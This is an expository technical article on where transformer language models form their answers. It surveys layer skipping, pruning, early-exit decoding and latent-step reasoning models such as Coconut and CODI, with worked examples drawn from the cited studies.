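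When every example swaps the labels in the same way, a model that follows the examples is arguably doing the task correctly. The later layers may be applying a rule that the earlier ones haven't picked up, so the drop in accuracy after layer 16 need not mean that the model knew the truth and abandoned it. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with the arbitrary labels A and B, the early layers did no better than chance, so they were relying on the usual meanings of the words. But the late drop also appeared with random labels, where there is no consistent rule to follow. The middle layers were less misled than the later ones but still often wrong, and their 47.7% accuracy was far below the 65.5% that GPT-J reached with correct examples.

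These experiments used image networks from the 2010s and language models released by 2023, none of which produced long written reasoning. *Layer by Layer* (2025) later found that a middle layer beat the last one on nearly every task in a text-embedding benchmark, which covers uses such as comparing documents. This does not show that the model reaches an answer and then loses it, because a middle state can summarize a text better than the last one without containing an answer.

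### What changes when a late layer is skipped

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, argue that the second half of a model mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token. Their main subject was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer $k$ added to the hidden state:

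$$\frac{\lVert u^{(k)} - \tilde{u}^{(k)} \rVert}{\lVert u^{(k)} \rVert}$$

Here $u^{(k)}$ is the update from layer $k$ in the normal run, and $\tilde{u}^{(k)}$ is its update when layer $s$ is missing. A value of 0 means that layer $k$'s update is the same with or without layer $s$.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the later layers' updates. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the output probabilities about as strongly. The late layers thus seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another.

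In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to some position in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model hardly affected those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So what the late layers compute at one token is little used in processing later tokens.

In the same model, the logit lens's predictions also begin to approach the final output around the middle layers. Their KL divergence from that output starts to fall, and the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the model's. Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of a single prompt token with an average state in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On an arithmetic prompt, this replacement disturbed the answer only when made in the first half of the layers. By the middle, the prompt information needed for the answer had apparently reached the answer position.

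This does not show that the late layers are idle. Csordás and colleagues measured the largest change in the full list of probabilities over all tokens and prompts. That change can be large even if the top token stays the same. For example, if the top token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 and a single rival gains the difference, their measure is 0.57. The maximum shows only that a layer matters for at least one token in one prompt, so it is compatible with the small effects that Belrose and colleagues found when they skipped single layers of Pythia 6.9B. Self-repair may also hide some of a layer's effect.

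Not every model has this division. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers appeared to work separately, and the model began to combine information across positions only at around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping late layers has weak effects in protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. But in one of them, ESM3, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effect.

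A related follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), reduces the logit-lens curves to a single number, the model's "effective depth". One of its rules places this depth at the layer where the KL divergence drops below half its maximum. In the invented eight-layer run from earlier, that would be layer 2, where "the" still ranks above Paris, so a model can pass its effective depth before its answer is the top guess.

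Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more depth for harder predictions. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and questions with different numbers of reasoning steps. With 20 examples at each level, the influential layers did not shift. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gupta and colleagues measured the layer at which a token becomes a lens's top prediction, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence later computation. Even if a model ran the same process on every problem, some tokens could still become the top prediction at later layers than others.

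### Why removing layers can look harmless

Developers *prune* layers, removing them permanently, to reduce the computation a model needs. Gromov and colleagues, cited by Csordás and colleagues, removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU but a larger loss on mathematics. Much of the disagreement about late layers arises because researchers measure different things after removing them.

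Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also reduced accuracy substantially. On GSM8K, which requires several written steps, removing a single layer of Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35 (the last), caused large drops in accuracy, of more than 50 points in the worst cases.

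These results are consistent with the finding that late layers hardly influence later tokens. The skipping experiments used fixed text, regardless of what the model would have written. When a model generates its own text, a damaged layer can change one word, and every later token then depends on that word. Small error rates also compound, so a model that gets each token right 99% of the time completes 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time.

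Comparing only the listed options also hides changes near the top of the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Benchmark Illusion* by deleting half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B. They tested the pruned model on questions that the intact model had answered correctly both in its own words and from a list. For 12% of these questions in English and 39% in Swahili, the pruned model could still pick the right answer from the list but could no longer produce it. In such cases, the first token of the right answer had typically slipped to third or fourth place. The study removed individual weights rather than whole layers, but if removing a late layer has a similar effect, a multiple-choice score will barely show it.

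But the scoring method doesn't explain everything. Whether a layer is needed can also depend on the task and the model. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and checked only the first token of the answer to 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Errors could not build up over a long text, and the model had no options to choose from, but accuracy still dropped substantially when the missing layer was near the middle. In a Qwen model, deeper layers mattered more for arithmetic. Summaries of news articles stayed largely stable in both models.

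Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether the remaining layers could learn to do the work of the removed ones. They removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the rest on answers from the intact model. The pruned model regained nearly 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that require written answers. Training directly on GSM8K problems raised a pruned Llama from 0.9% to 51.5% on that test, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Mistral recovered much less, reaching 11.3% compared with its original 46.1%. The remaining layers could learn part of what the removed layers had done, but the intact model was still using the removed layers for its written mathematics.

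## Can a model stop at the layer where the answer becomes readable?

Pruning removes the same layers for every token, whereas early-exit decoding chooses a stopping layer for each token separately. A model can then predict "the" after a few layers but run every layer to predict the first token of a name. The experiments in the last section compared each layer's reading with the final prediction. A model that stops early never computes that prediction, so it needs some other sign that the remaining layers would not change its answer.

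### The exit rule

After each layer, the model turns its state into a prediction and computes a confidence score $c^{(\ell)}$ between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the model outputs the prediction and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again. The exit layer is therefore

$$e = \min\{\ell : c^{(\ell)} \ge \lambda\}$$

or the last layer if no score reaches the threshold.

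*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compares three confidence scores on a small version of Google's T5, which uses eight layers to write its output. The first score is the gap between the probabilities of the top two tokens, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 give a score of 0.50. The second is the cosine similarity between the states before and after a layer, on the assumption that a state that has stopped changing will not change later. The third is a linear classifier's estimate of whether the current top token matches the one the last layer would give. The classifier was trained with the rest of the model frozen.

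The probability gap let the model skip the most layers on all three tasks that Schuster and colleagues tested, which were summarising news, translating and answering questions. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to score its whole vocabulary after every layer. In one setting for summaries, the model used an average of 5.73 of its eight layers but did more than twice as much arithmetic as the full run. They still estimate that it ran 1.41 times as fast, because the next layer can start while the scoring is still running.

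*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that 32-layer models were often overconfident in wrong answers at early layers. No confidence threshold preserved performance when the models could stop at any layer, so the paper allowed them to stop only from layer 16 onwards.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that 90% of exits are right, so Schuster and colleagues test how different thresholds affect whole answers. They first choose a tolerance $\delta$, the largest average difference they will accept between answers with and without exits, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. They then generate both versions of the answer for $n$ sample prompts, starting with a strict threshold and lowering it step by step.

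At each step they calculate how surprising the measured average difference $\hat{E}$ would be if the true average were above the tolerance. When $\hat{E}$ is below $\delta$, a simple bound on that probability is

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

They stop at the first threshold where $p$ exceeds 0.05 and use the one before it. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, a measured difference of 0.04 gives $p = 0.027$ and passes. A difference of 0.05 gives $p = 0.082$ and fails, although it is only half the tolerance. (In practice they use a tighter bound, which wastes less of the tolerance.)

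This procedure gives a threshold that meets the tolerance with at least 95% probability if new prompts come from the same source as the sample. The tolerance applies to the average over prompts, so a single answer can differ from the full model's by much more. The full model's answer can also be wrong. When reference answers are available, Schuster and colleagues can instead use them to score both sets of answers and limit how much worse the early-exit answers score than the full model's.

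Loosening the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.25 reduced the average number of layers used for summaries from 5.73 to 2.62 and raised the estimated speedup from 1.41x to 2.57x. The largest speedup across all tasks and settings was about 3.5x. These results are from 2022, on a small model trained to make predictions at every layer.

Schuster and colleagues also found that changing a token near the start of an answer did more harm than changing a later one, because more text depends on it. So they tried a threshold that starts high and falls as the answer gets longer, which gave finer control over the balance between speed and quality.

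### How savings and errors add up

Suppose that a 32-layer model exits at layer 16 for 60% of its tokens and runs all its layers for the other 40%. The average depth is

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 32 = 22.4 \text{ layers}$$

This skips 30% of the layers, so the model can run at most 1.43 times as fast, not counting the time spent computing confidence scores.

Suppose 2% of the exited tokens differ from what the full model would have written. A 100-token answer contains 60 exited tokens. If each independently has a 2% chance of differing, the chance that all 60 match the full model's output is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. For 99% of such answers to be unchanged, only about one exited token in 6,000 could differ.

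Real errors are not independent. They may cluster in difficult passages, which would leave more answers with no errors. One error can also lead to others later in the text. Some errors may be harmless, as in Schuster and colleagues' example of a concert that was "long and wonderful" instead of "wonderful and long".

It is also harder to save computation this way when a server processes many requests together, as most do. In a batch of eight requests, with a 60% chance of an exit for each, all eight tokens exit at layer 16 in only 1.7% of steps. Otherwise, a simple server must either force some tokens to exit before the rule allows or keep running the ones that were ready to stop. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) describes a system that avoids forced exits. The paper reports 2.2 times the usual throughput on Llama-2-70B under assumptions that include 90% of tokens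 exiting a quarter of the way through. But it adds that today's early-exit models lose a lot of quality when they exit that often.

### The missing states

Stopping early also leaves a gap that later tokens may run into. At each layer, attention uses two vectors for every earlier token: a *key*, which determines how much weight the token gets, and a *value*, the transformed copy that the weight multiplies. The model stores these so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A token that exits at layer 16 has no keys or values for layers 17 to 32, and the next token may go all the way to layer 32 and need them. (Cutting written reasoning short leaves no such gap, because every token already written has gone through all the layers.)

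One solution is to save the exited token's state and run the missing layers when a later token needs their output. This keeps the model's normal computation but loses much of the saving. Another is to require each token to exit at the same layer as the previous token or earlier, so that no token needs a layer its predecessors skipped. But then a hard token late in the answer can't use the extra layers it needs. A third is to hide exited tokens from the deeper layers, but those layers then lack part of the text.

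Schuster and colleagues instead copy the exit state $h^{(e)}$ upwards and let each skipped layer compute its own key and value from it:

$$k^{(\ell)} = h^{(e)} W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad v^{(\ell)} = h^{(e)} W_V^{(\ell)} \qquad \text{for } \ell > e$$

Here $W_K^{(\ell)}$ and $W_V^{(\ell)}$ are the layer's usual key and value matrices. The skipped layers all start from the same state, so they can compute their keys and values in parallel, and they omit the rest of their computation.

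To isolate the effect of copying states, Schuster and colleagues used an *oracle*, an exit rule that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's prediction. Exits could then cause errors only through the copied states. The summaries scored 38.24 on overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model, while using an average of 1.53 layers per token. When they copied the exit layer's finished keys and values instead of its state, the score fell to 23.02, evidently because each layer needs keys and values computed with its own matrices.

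That result comes from a small model trained for exits, and copying may work less well elsewhere. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared all four solutions on Llama 3.2 1B. It estimated that exiting at the best layer for each token could make the model 3.3 times as fast, with a 6% drop in accuracy, if filling the gap and deciding when to exit took no time. In practice, none of the four came close. Hiding exited tokens, for instance, made the model run more layers to reach the same accuracy.

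The problem also affects *looped* models, which pass a token through the same layers several times. According to *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), the code for one such model, Ouro, reports early exits but still computes every loop. The paper proposes that later tokens use the keys and values from a token's exit loop in place of the missing ones.

### Training the early layers to predict

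A model's unembedding is trained to read only the last layer's state, so simply stopping at a middle layer often gives poor text. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Llama 1 7B writing a short piece of code. On average, the final token first appeared after 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The token "range" was the top prediction at layer 7, was replaced between layers 22 and 26, and then returned. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, took all 32 layers.

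Elhoushi and colleagues therefore changed the training in two ways. They randomly skipped layers, with a probability that rose from zero at the first layer to 10% or 20% at the last, so that the model would rely less on its later layers. They also trained the model to predict the correct next token from earlier layers, using the same unembedding. Doing this at every layer in every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they used only some of the layers in each step and gave predictions from later layers more weight.

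The extra training improved predictions from the middle of Llama 2 7B. At layer 16, perplexity on Wikipedia fell from 1,900 to 8.1, while at layer 32, the last layer, it stayed at 4.3. But good next-token predictions are not enough for a good answer. On an open-ended question test, the retrained model scored 4.1% from layer 16 and 23.2% from layer 32.

Elhoushi and colleagues use the early layers only to write a draft, which the remaining layers then check. In one test, Llama 2 7B drafted 12 tokens using its first eight layers, then ran the other 24 layers on all 12 at once. It kept the draft up to the first token that differed from the full model's choice, and used the full model's choice there instead. This method, called *self-speculative decoding*, works because a model can check several tokens together much faster than it can write them one by one.

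Suppose the full model accepts the first five of the 12 tokens and corrects the sixth. The draft takes 12 × 8 = 96 layer steps in sequence, and the check takes 24 more. That makes 120 steps for six tokens, or 20 per token instead of the usual 32, so the method saves time. But all 12 drafted tokens went through 32 layers, and the answer grew by only six tokens, so the model did twice the normal amount of computation per token. If the full model rejects too many drafted tokens, the method no longer saves time.

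On news summaries, the retrained Llama 2 7B generated 232 tokens per second when it always stopped at layer 8, compared with 63 for the original model at full depth. But its summaries scored much worse, with an overlap score of 0.012 instead of 0.079. With checking, it generated 128 tokens per second and scored 0.078. Across models and tasks, the checked version ran 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

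Checking protects against bad drafts but not against damage from the retraining. Retraining Llama 3 8B reduced its perplexity at layer 16 from about 110,000 to 12.2, but its last layer's score fell from 66.5% to 60.5% on MMLU and from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's longer original training may have made its middle layers harder to adapt. In a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they found that more training made the middle layer's predictions much worse unless they also trained that layer to predict.

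### Results on newer models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested whether newer models can still exit early without retraining. They applied each model's own unembedding at every layer and used an oracle that stopped once the logits were similar enough to the final ones. For each model and test, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than 5% accuracy. The table also gives their "adaptability score", which combines similarity to the final logits with the share of layers left to skip, averaged over all exit layers.

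| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

The skipped shares, which Wei and colleagues describe as an upper limit, are a limit only for this rule. The rule compares scores for every token in the vocabulary, including the thousands that the model would never choose, so a layer can fail even when its top token is right. The oracle in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* required only the top token to match. A rule like that would probably have allowed earlier exits here too, as would a readout with a trained map, such as a tuned lens.

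The decline across generations is also uneven. GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model, has the highest score in the table, and Qwen3-8B scores far above Qwen2-7B. There is better evidence that training itself makes early exits harder. Wei and colleagues compared saved versions of Pythia-12B and found that its middle layers became less similar to the last layer as training went on, which agrees with the experiment by Elhoushi and colleagues. Larger models generally scored higher within a family, so results from small models may understate what is possible with large ones.

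High exit rates need careful reading, because a model can be counted as exiting early even when it runs every layer. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *TIDE*, trained small classifiers to choose exit layers for DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B. They report that 98% to 99% of the DeepSeek model's tokens exited early while it solved a maths problem. All of these exits were at "layer 31", and the system still runs every layer to avoid missing keys and values. The paper seems to number layers from zero, so layer 31 may be the last one. Speed rose by 5% to 8% in three tests and fell by 16% in a fourth, but the gains can't have come from skipping layers, since none were skipped.

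Shen and Zou report larger gains on Llama 3.1 8B, but most of the speed comes from using 4-bit weights. When a token exits, it continues through 4-bit copies of the remaining layers, which run faster than the originals and fill in the missing keys and values. On GSM8K, tokens left the original layers after about three of 32 on average. The model ran 1.78 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. Using 4-bit weights for the whole model made it 1.88 times as fast, but accuracy fell to 69.8%. With a better method of making the 4-bit copies, accuracy was 77.3% with exits and 76.2% without. In this test, the exit rule therefore improved accuracy by a few points at most over using 4-bit weights throughout.

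### What a successful exit proves

If a model stops at layer 16 and writes the same token as the full run, its first 16 layers were enough to produce that token under that exit rule. For a single token, this adds nothing to a logit-lens reading at layer 16, since both apply the same unembedding to the same state. Stopping early provides new evidence only when the model continues writing, because it must then produce later tokens without the skipped computation. Even then, a system that copies states to the skipped layers still uses their key and value matrices, so it hasn't removed those layers completely.

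The later layers may still have been active in the full run. They might have raised the token's probability from 0.55 to 0.95, or added a second copy of the answer, as in the adding model. Self-speculative decoding is even weaker evidence that the later layers are unnecessary, because every token it keeps has gone through all the layers. In tests on news summaries, the full Llama 2 7B model accepted about 69% of the drafted tokens.

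A failed exit doesn't show that the answer was missing, either, because the state may hold it in a form that the unembedding can't use. Retraining the model, as Elhoushi and colleagues did, can't settle this because it changes the early layers. Their training lowered Llama 3 8B's perplexity at layer 16 from 110,000 to 12.2, but the information may already have been there, or the training may have moved it there. Training only an exit head, such as a tuned lens, while keeping the model frozen does test the original model's states.

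## When does the answer appear in models that reason in hidden steps, and which steps matter?

Latent steps add computation before the model writes anything, unlike an early exit, which shortens the computation behind one token. Most of the experiments described here use models built with the Coconut or CODI method, usually with six latent steps.

### How Coconut and CODI produce latent steps

In both methods, a special marker after the question starts the latent phase. From the marker onwards, each last hidden state becomes the input at the next position:

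$$x_{p+1} = h^{(L)}_{p}$$

Here $x_{p+1}$ is the input vector at position $p+1$, and $h^{(L)}_{p}$ is the last hidden state at position $p$. An end marker closes the latent phase after a fixed number of steps. CODI also passes each state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. Every latent step has its own position in the sequence, so later steps and the answer tokens can attend to it as they would to a written word.

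Coconut learns from written solutions. In one training problem, 30% of a company's 600 employees got a promotion, 10% got a bonus, and the model has to find how many got neither. The written solution is three equations, ending in 360. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) explain in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that the model first learns to write out such steps. Each later stage of training replaces one more written step with a latent one, until no written steps remain. The latent vectors only have to help the model predict the remaining text.

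CODI trains a single model on two versions of each problem. In one version, the model writes out the reasoning and the answer. In the other, it takes its latent steps and writes only the answer. The training loss also compares the hidden states of the two runs just before the answer. In outline, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \big\lVert h_{\text{latent}} - h_{\text{written}} \big\rVert_1$$

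where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$ are the usual losses for predicting the right tokens, and the last term adds up the absolute differences between the entries of the two states. That term adjusts only the latent run. The latent steps therefore learn to leave the model in roughly the state that written reasoning would have left it in.

*Recurrent-depth* models, which include the looped models of the previous section, repeat their layers at one position instead. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describe this as imitating a deeper network without lengthening the sequence. Researchers can apply a lens to that position after each loop, but they have no separate steps to delete or swap, so results for Coconut and CODI may not apply to these models. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*,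 cite earlier work in which probes gave inconsistent readings on such models.

### Zeroing one step, and stopping early

Li and colleagues studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B. All of them take six latent steps. The researchers tested the models on 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 1,221 everyday five-option questions from CommonsenseQA.

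Each step was zeroed in turn to measure the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more, at their most sensitive steps. On CommonsenseQA, the rate mostly stayed below 10%. In several models the rate peaked at a middle step, and it did not simply rise or fall from step 1 to step 6. Coconut models generally changed more answers than CODI models built on the same base, and models built on stronger bases changed fewer.

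They also stopped the latent phase after each step $k$ and let the model answer. Let $y_i^*$ be the correct answer to question $i$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(\le k)}$ the answer the model gives after $k$ steps. The earliest successful step for that question is

$$k_i = \min\{k : \hat{y}_i^{(\le k)} = y_i^*\}$$

or infinity if the model never answers correctly. The *solved fraction* is the share of the $N$ questions with a success by step $k$:

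$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{k_i \le k\}$$

On CommonsenseQA, the fraction of questions solved typically rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising, in several cases up to step 6. Stronger base models tended to solve more questions after a single step. The shape of the curve did not depend consistently on whether the model used Coconut or CODI.

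Li and colleagues conclude that arithmetic relies more on the latent steps than commonsense questions do. They also suggest that later steps may stabilise an answer that is already decodable. If the model still produces the answer when its latent reasoning is stopped after $k$ steps, those steps are sufficient. This doesn't show that the $k$-th vector already contained the answer, because the model still runs all its layers to produce the answer and can still attend to the question.

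### What the two measures count

The solved fraction counts a question as solved from the first step where the model answers correctly, so the curve never falls. Suppose the correct option is A and the model, stopped after each step, answers B, D, D, A, D, D. The question counts as solved from step 4 onwards, although the model's final answer is wrong.

If a model guessed independently among five options at every step, the chance of at least one correct guess in $k$ steps would be $1 - 0.8^k$:

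| Steps allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved fraction from guessing alone | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The guessing curve climbs fastest at the start and then flattens, much like the curves for CommonsenseQA. Real models don't guess afresh at each step, however. If a model picked one random option and kept it, the solved fraction would stay at 0.20, so the true effect of chance lies between these cases. GSM8K answers are open-ended numbers, so lucky guesses are much rarer. Plotting ordinary accuracy after each step would remove the problem, because a question would stop counting as solved once the model moved away from the right answer.

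The flip rates for the two tests aren't fully comparable either. If zeroing a step completely scrambled the answer, one answer in five on CommonsenseQA would still stay the same by chance, so the flip rate would be about 80%, compared with close to 100% on GSM8K. That difference accounts for only a small part of the gap. Unstable wrong answers may account for more, since a change from one wrong number to another also counts as a flip. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, the Coconut version of GPT-2 solved only 33.1% of problems from an expanded version of GSM8K. A model like that has many wrong answers that a small disturbance could change, and we can learn little from those changes about which steps help it get problems right.

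Zeroing can exaggerate a step's importance by creating abnormal states, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but it can also understate it by removing too little. It overwrites the vector that enters a step, but the step's layers still run. Their attention can collect information from the question and earlier steps again, so a low flip rate may mean that the model recovered the erased information.

### Whether the model needs latent steps at all

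The solved fraction starts at one latent step, so it can't show how many questions the model would have answered with none. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, inserting the end marker after zero to five of the six latent steps. They compared each early answer with the model's answer after all six, and recorded the step at which the two first matched and the step from which they kept matching.

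Two of the tests, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, are logic puzzles in which the model reads a list of statements such as "every A is a B" and decides which category something belongs to. On these puzzles, the models that reason in latent steps rarely needed any of them to reach their final answer, while models that wrote their reasoning out needed 47% to 98% of it. On the arithmetic problems, all the models needed at least some of their steps.

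This casts doubt on Hao and colleagues' suggestion that Coconut succeeds because its latent steps follow several paths through the puzzle in parallel. The Coconut version of GPT-2 solved 98.0% of ProsQA, compared with 76.0% for a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately and 74.2% for one that wrote out its reasoning. But the model that answered immediately had never seen the written solutions that Coconut trains on. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps or after written reasoning, all with the same weights. On both puzzles, Coconut did no better with latent steps than without, and CODI's results with and without them differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Coconut's earlier advantage apparently came from its training. The models may still carry out some kind of search while reading the question, but they don't need the latent steps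 for it.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B. They published preliminary results from this short research sprint as a blog post. The table gives the accuracy of one model in its three modes.

| Test | Immediate answer | Latent steps | Written reasoning |
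|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |
| MultiArith | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

Latent steps helped on all three arithmetic tests but made no clear difference on CommonsenseQA. This is a simple explanation for the early plateau that Li and colleagues found there. If their models also gained nothing from latent steps on that test, most of the answers that became "decodable" after step 1 would have been available before it. Even on GSM8K, the six steps raised this model's score by only about five points over answering immediately.

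Chang and colleagues removed latent steps from the end of the sequence and counted how many answers changed. Removing all the steps changed 10.7% of answers and lowered the probability of the target answer by about 14% on average (a drop of 0.15 in its logarithm). Keeping only the first step changed 8.7% of answers, just two percentage points fewer, though the researchers call the early steps critical.

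Their other interventions each edited a single early vector, and both changed more answers than removing every step did. Turning the vector towards a state that supports the answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it in the direction that most increased the probability of the right answer changed 24.1%. These edits add information about the answer that the original vector may not have held. The results therefore show that the model responds when a latent step is edited, but not how much it relies on that step in a normal run.

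Chang and colleagues also moved the whole latent sequence from one question into the run for another. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95.0% when they did the same with written reasoning. They emphasise that the latent transplants shifted the model towards the other question's answer more consistently than the written ones did, but so few answers changed that the model must have been answering mostly from the question it was asked.

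### Intermediate results at particular steps

On arithmetic, where latent steps do help, researchers have found recognisable numbers in them. Cywinski and colleagues wrote problems with three calculations. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5, and then each member recruits 2 more, so the calculations are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed 8 strongly at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 prompts, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these vectors even when the model's answer was wrong.

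The final answer, 24, did not appear in the latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to the training data, whose written solutions left out the last calculation. The answer did appear in a Coconut example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, where the problem was to add 3 × 10 minutes and 8 × 5 minutes. The lens ranked 30 first at one position, 40 first at a later one, and the answer, 70, first at the last position. The answer may therefore become readable earlier or later depending on how much of the written solution the latent steps replaced.

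Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such sequences systematically. They took the lens's top ten tokens at each latent position and worked backwards from the answer, requiring the numbers in every calculation to appear before its result. The share of correctly answered problems for which they found a complete reference solution reached 65% to 93%, depending on the model. With ten tokens at each position, matches could easily occur by chance, so they ran the same search with solutions to other problems of equal length as a control. They found solutions less often when the model had answered incorrectly.

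To test whether the model uses the numbers, Cywinski and colleagues replaced single latent vectors with averages from other prompts. At the third and fifth vectors, averages from prompts with different intermediate values clearly lowered accuracy, while averages from prompts with the same values left it unchanged. Neither replacement mattered at the other vectors. Random vectors in the last two positions didn't lower accuracy either, so this model seems to do no useful latent computation after it has the second intermediate value.

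They also checked whether each replacement produced the new answer it should. For example, if the fifth vector comes to represent 20 instead of 16, the team problem should end in 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than when a random vector was used, though still not very often. The prompt still supported the original answer, and Cywinski and colleagues found that the model could work out part of the solution directly from the prompt.

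They therefore removed the numbers from the prompt by averaging its hidden states over 50 versions of the problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Adding back the latent vectors brought accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% with the prompt intact. Vectors averaged over other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, which is good evidence that the values carry most of the useful information. But the latent vectors alone were enough for well under half of the problems the model could normally solve.

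The step at which a lens finds a value depends on how the latent vectors are numbered. A model with six latent steps produces seven vectors, including the one output at the start marker, which Cywinski and colleagues count as the first. They find the two intermediate values at vectors 3 and 5, which would be vectors 2 and 4 if counting started at zero.

A blogger ran into this difficulty when applying tuned lenses to the same CODI model. The blogger reported finding the final answer at odd steps on one prompt, but over many problems the detection rates were highest at steps 2 and 4. The posts count steps from zero, so these are the third and fifth vectors, which hold the intermediate values. The odd-step result is also doubtful because it comes from the team problem, where the blogger looked for 10, the sum of 3, 5 and 2, although the correct answer is 24. On another prompt, the answer had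 no consistent position. These informal results don't establish that a tuned lens can recover the final answer from any particular latent step.

### A number that remains readable after it stops mattering

Liang and Pan wanted a task in which they knew every intermediate result and the model couldn't manage without its latent steps. They trained a small CODI model, with three layers, on chains of multiplication. The simplest version takes three numbers and computes

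$$s_2 = (x_1 x_2 + 1) \bmod 50, \qquad s_3 = (s_2 x_3 + 1) \bmod 50$$

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 13 and the answer $s_3$ is 16.

The logit lens could read $s_2$ at all six latent steps, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. A linear probe recovered it at every step with close to 100% accuracy. These readings alone might suggest that all six steps matter about equally.

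They then swapped states between pairs of problems that shared $x_3$ but had different intermediate results. The inputs 2, 3 and 5 give an intermediate result of 7 and an answer of 36. If the model uses the state copied from that run, it should answer 36 instead of 16. In a separate test, they prevented the answer position from attending to any latent step or marker except one. The table shows both results, with dashes for values that Liang and Pan do not report.

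| Position | Answer changes after the swap | Answer becomes the other problem's | Accuracy with only this position left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Step 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Step 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | – | 0% | 4% |

At step 5, a probe reads the intermediate result almost perfectly, but swapping in the result from another problem rarely makes the model give that problem's answer. Step 5 still holds useful information, because the model reaches 47% accuracy when it is the only latent step the answer position can attend to. Most likely, steps 1 to 4 keep their own copies of the original number, and the answer position relies mainly on those. This is the same situation as in the adding model with two copies of its answer,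 but in a trained network.

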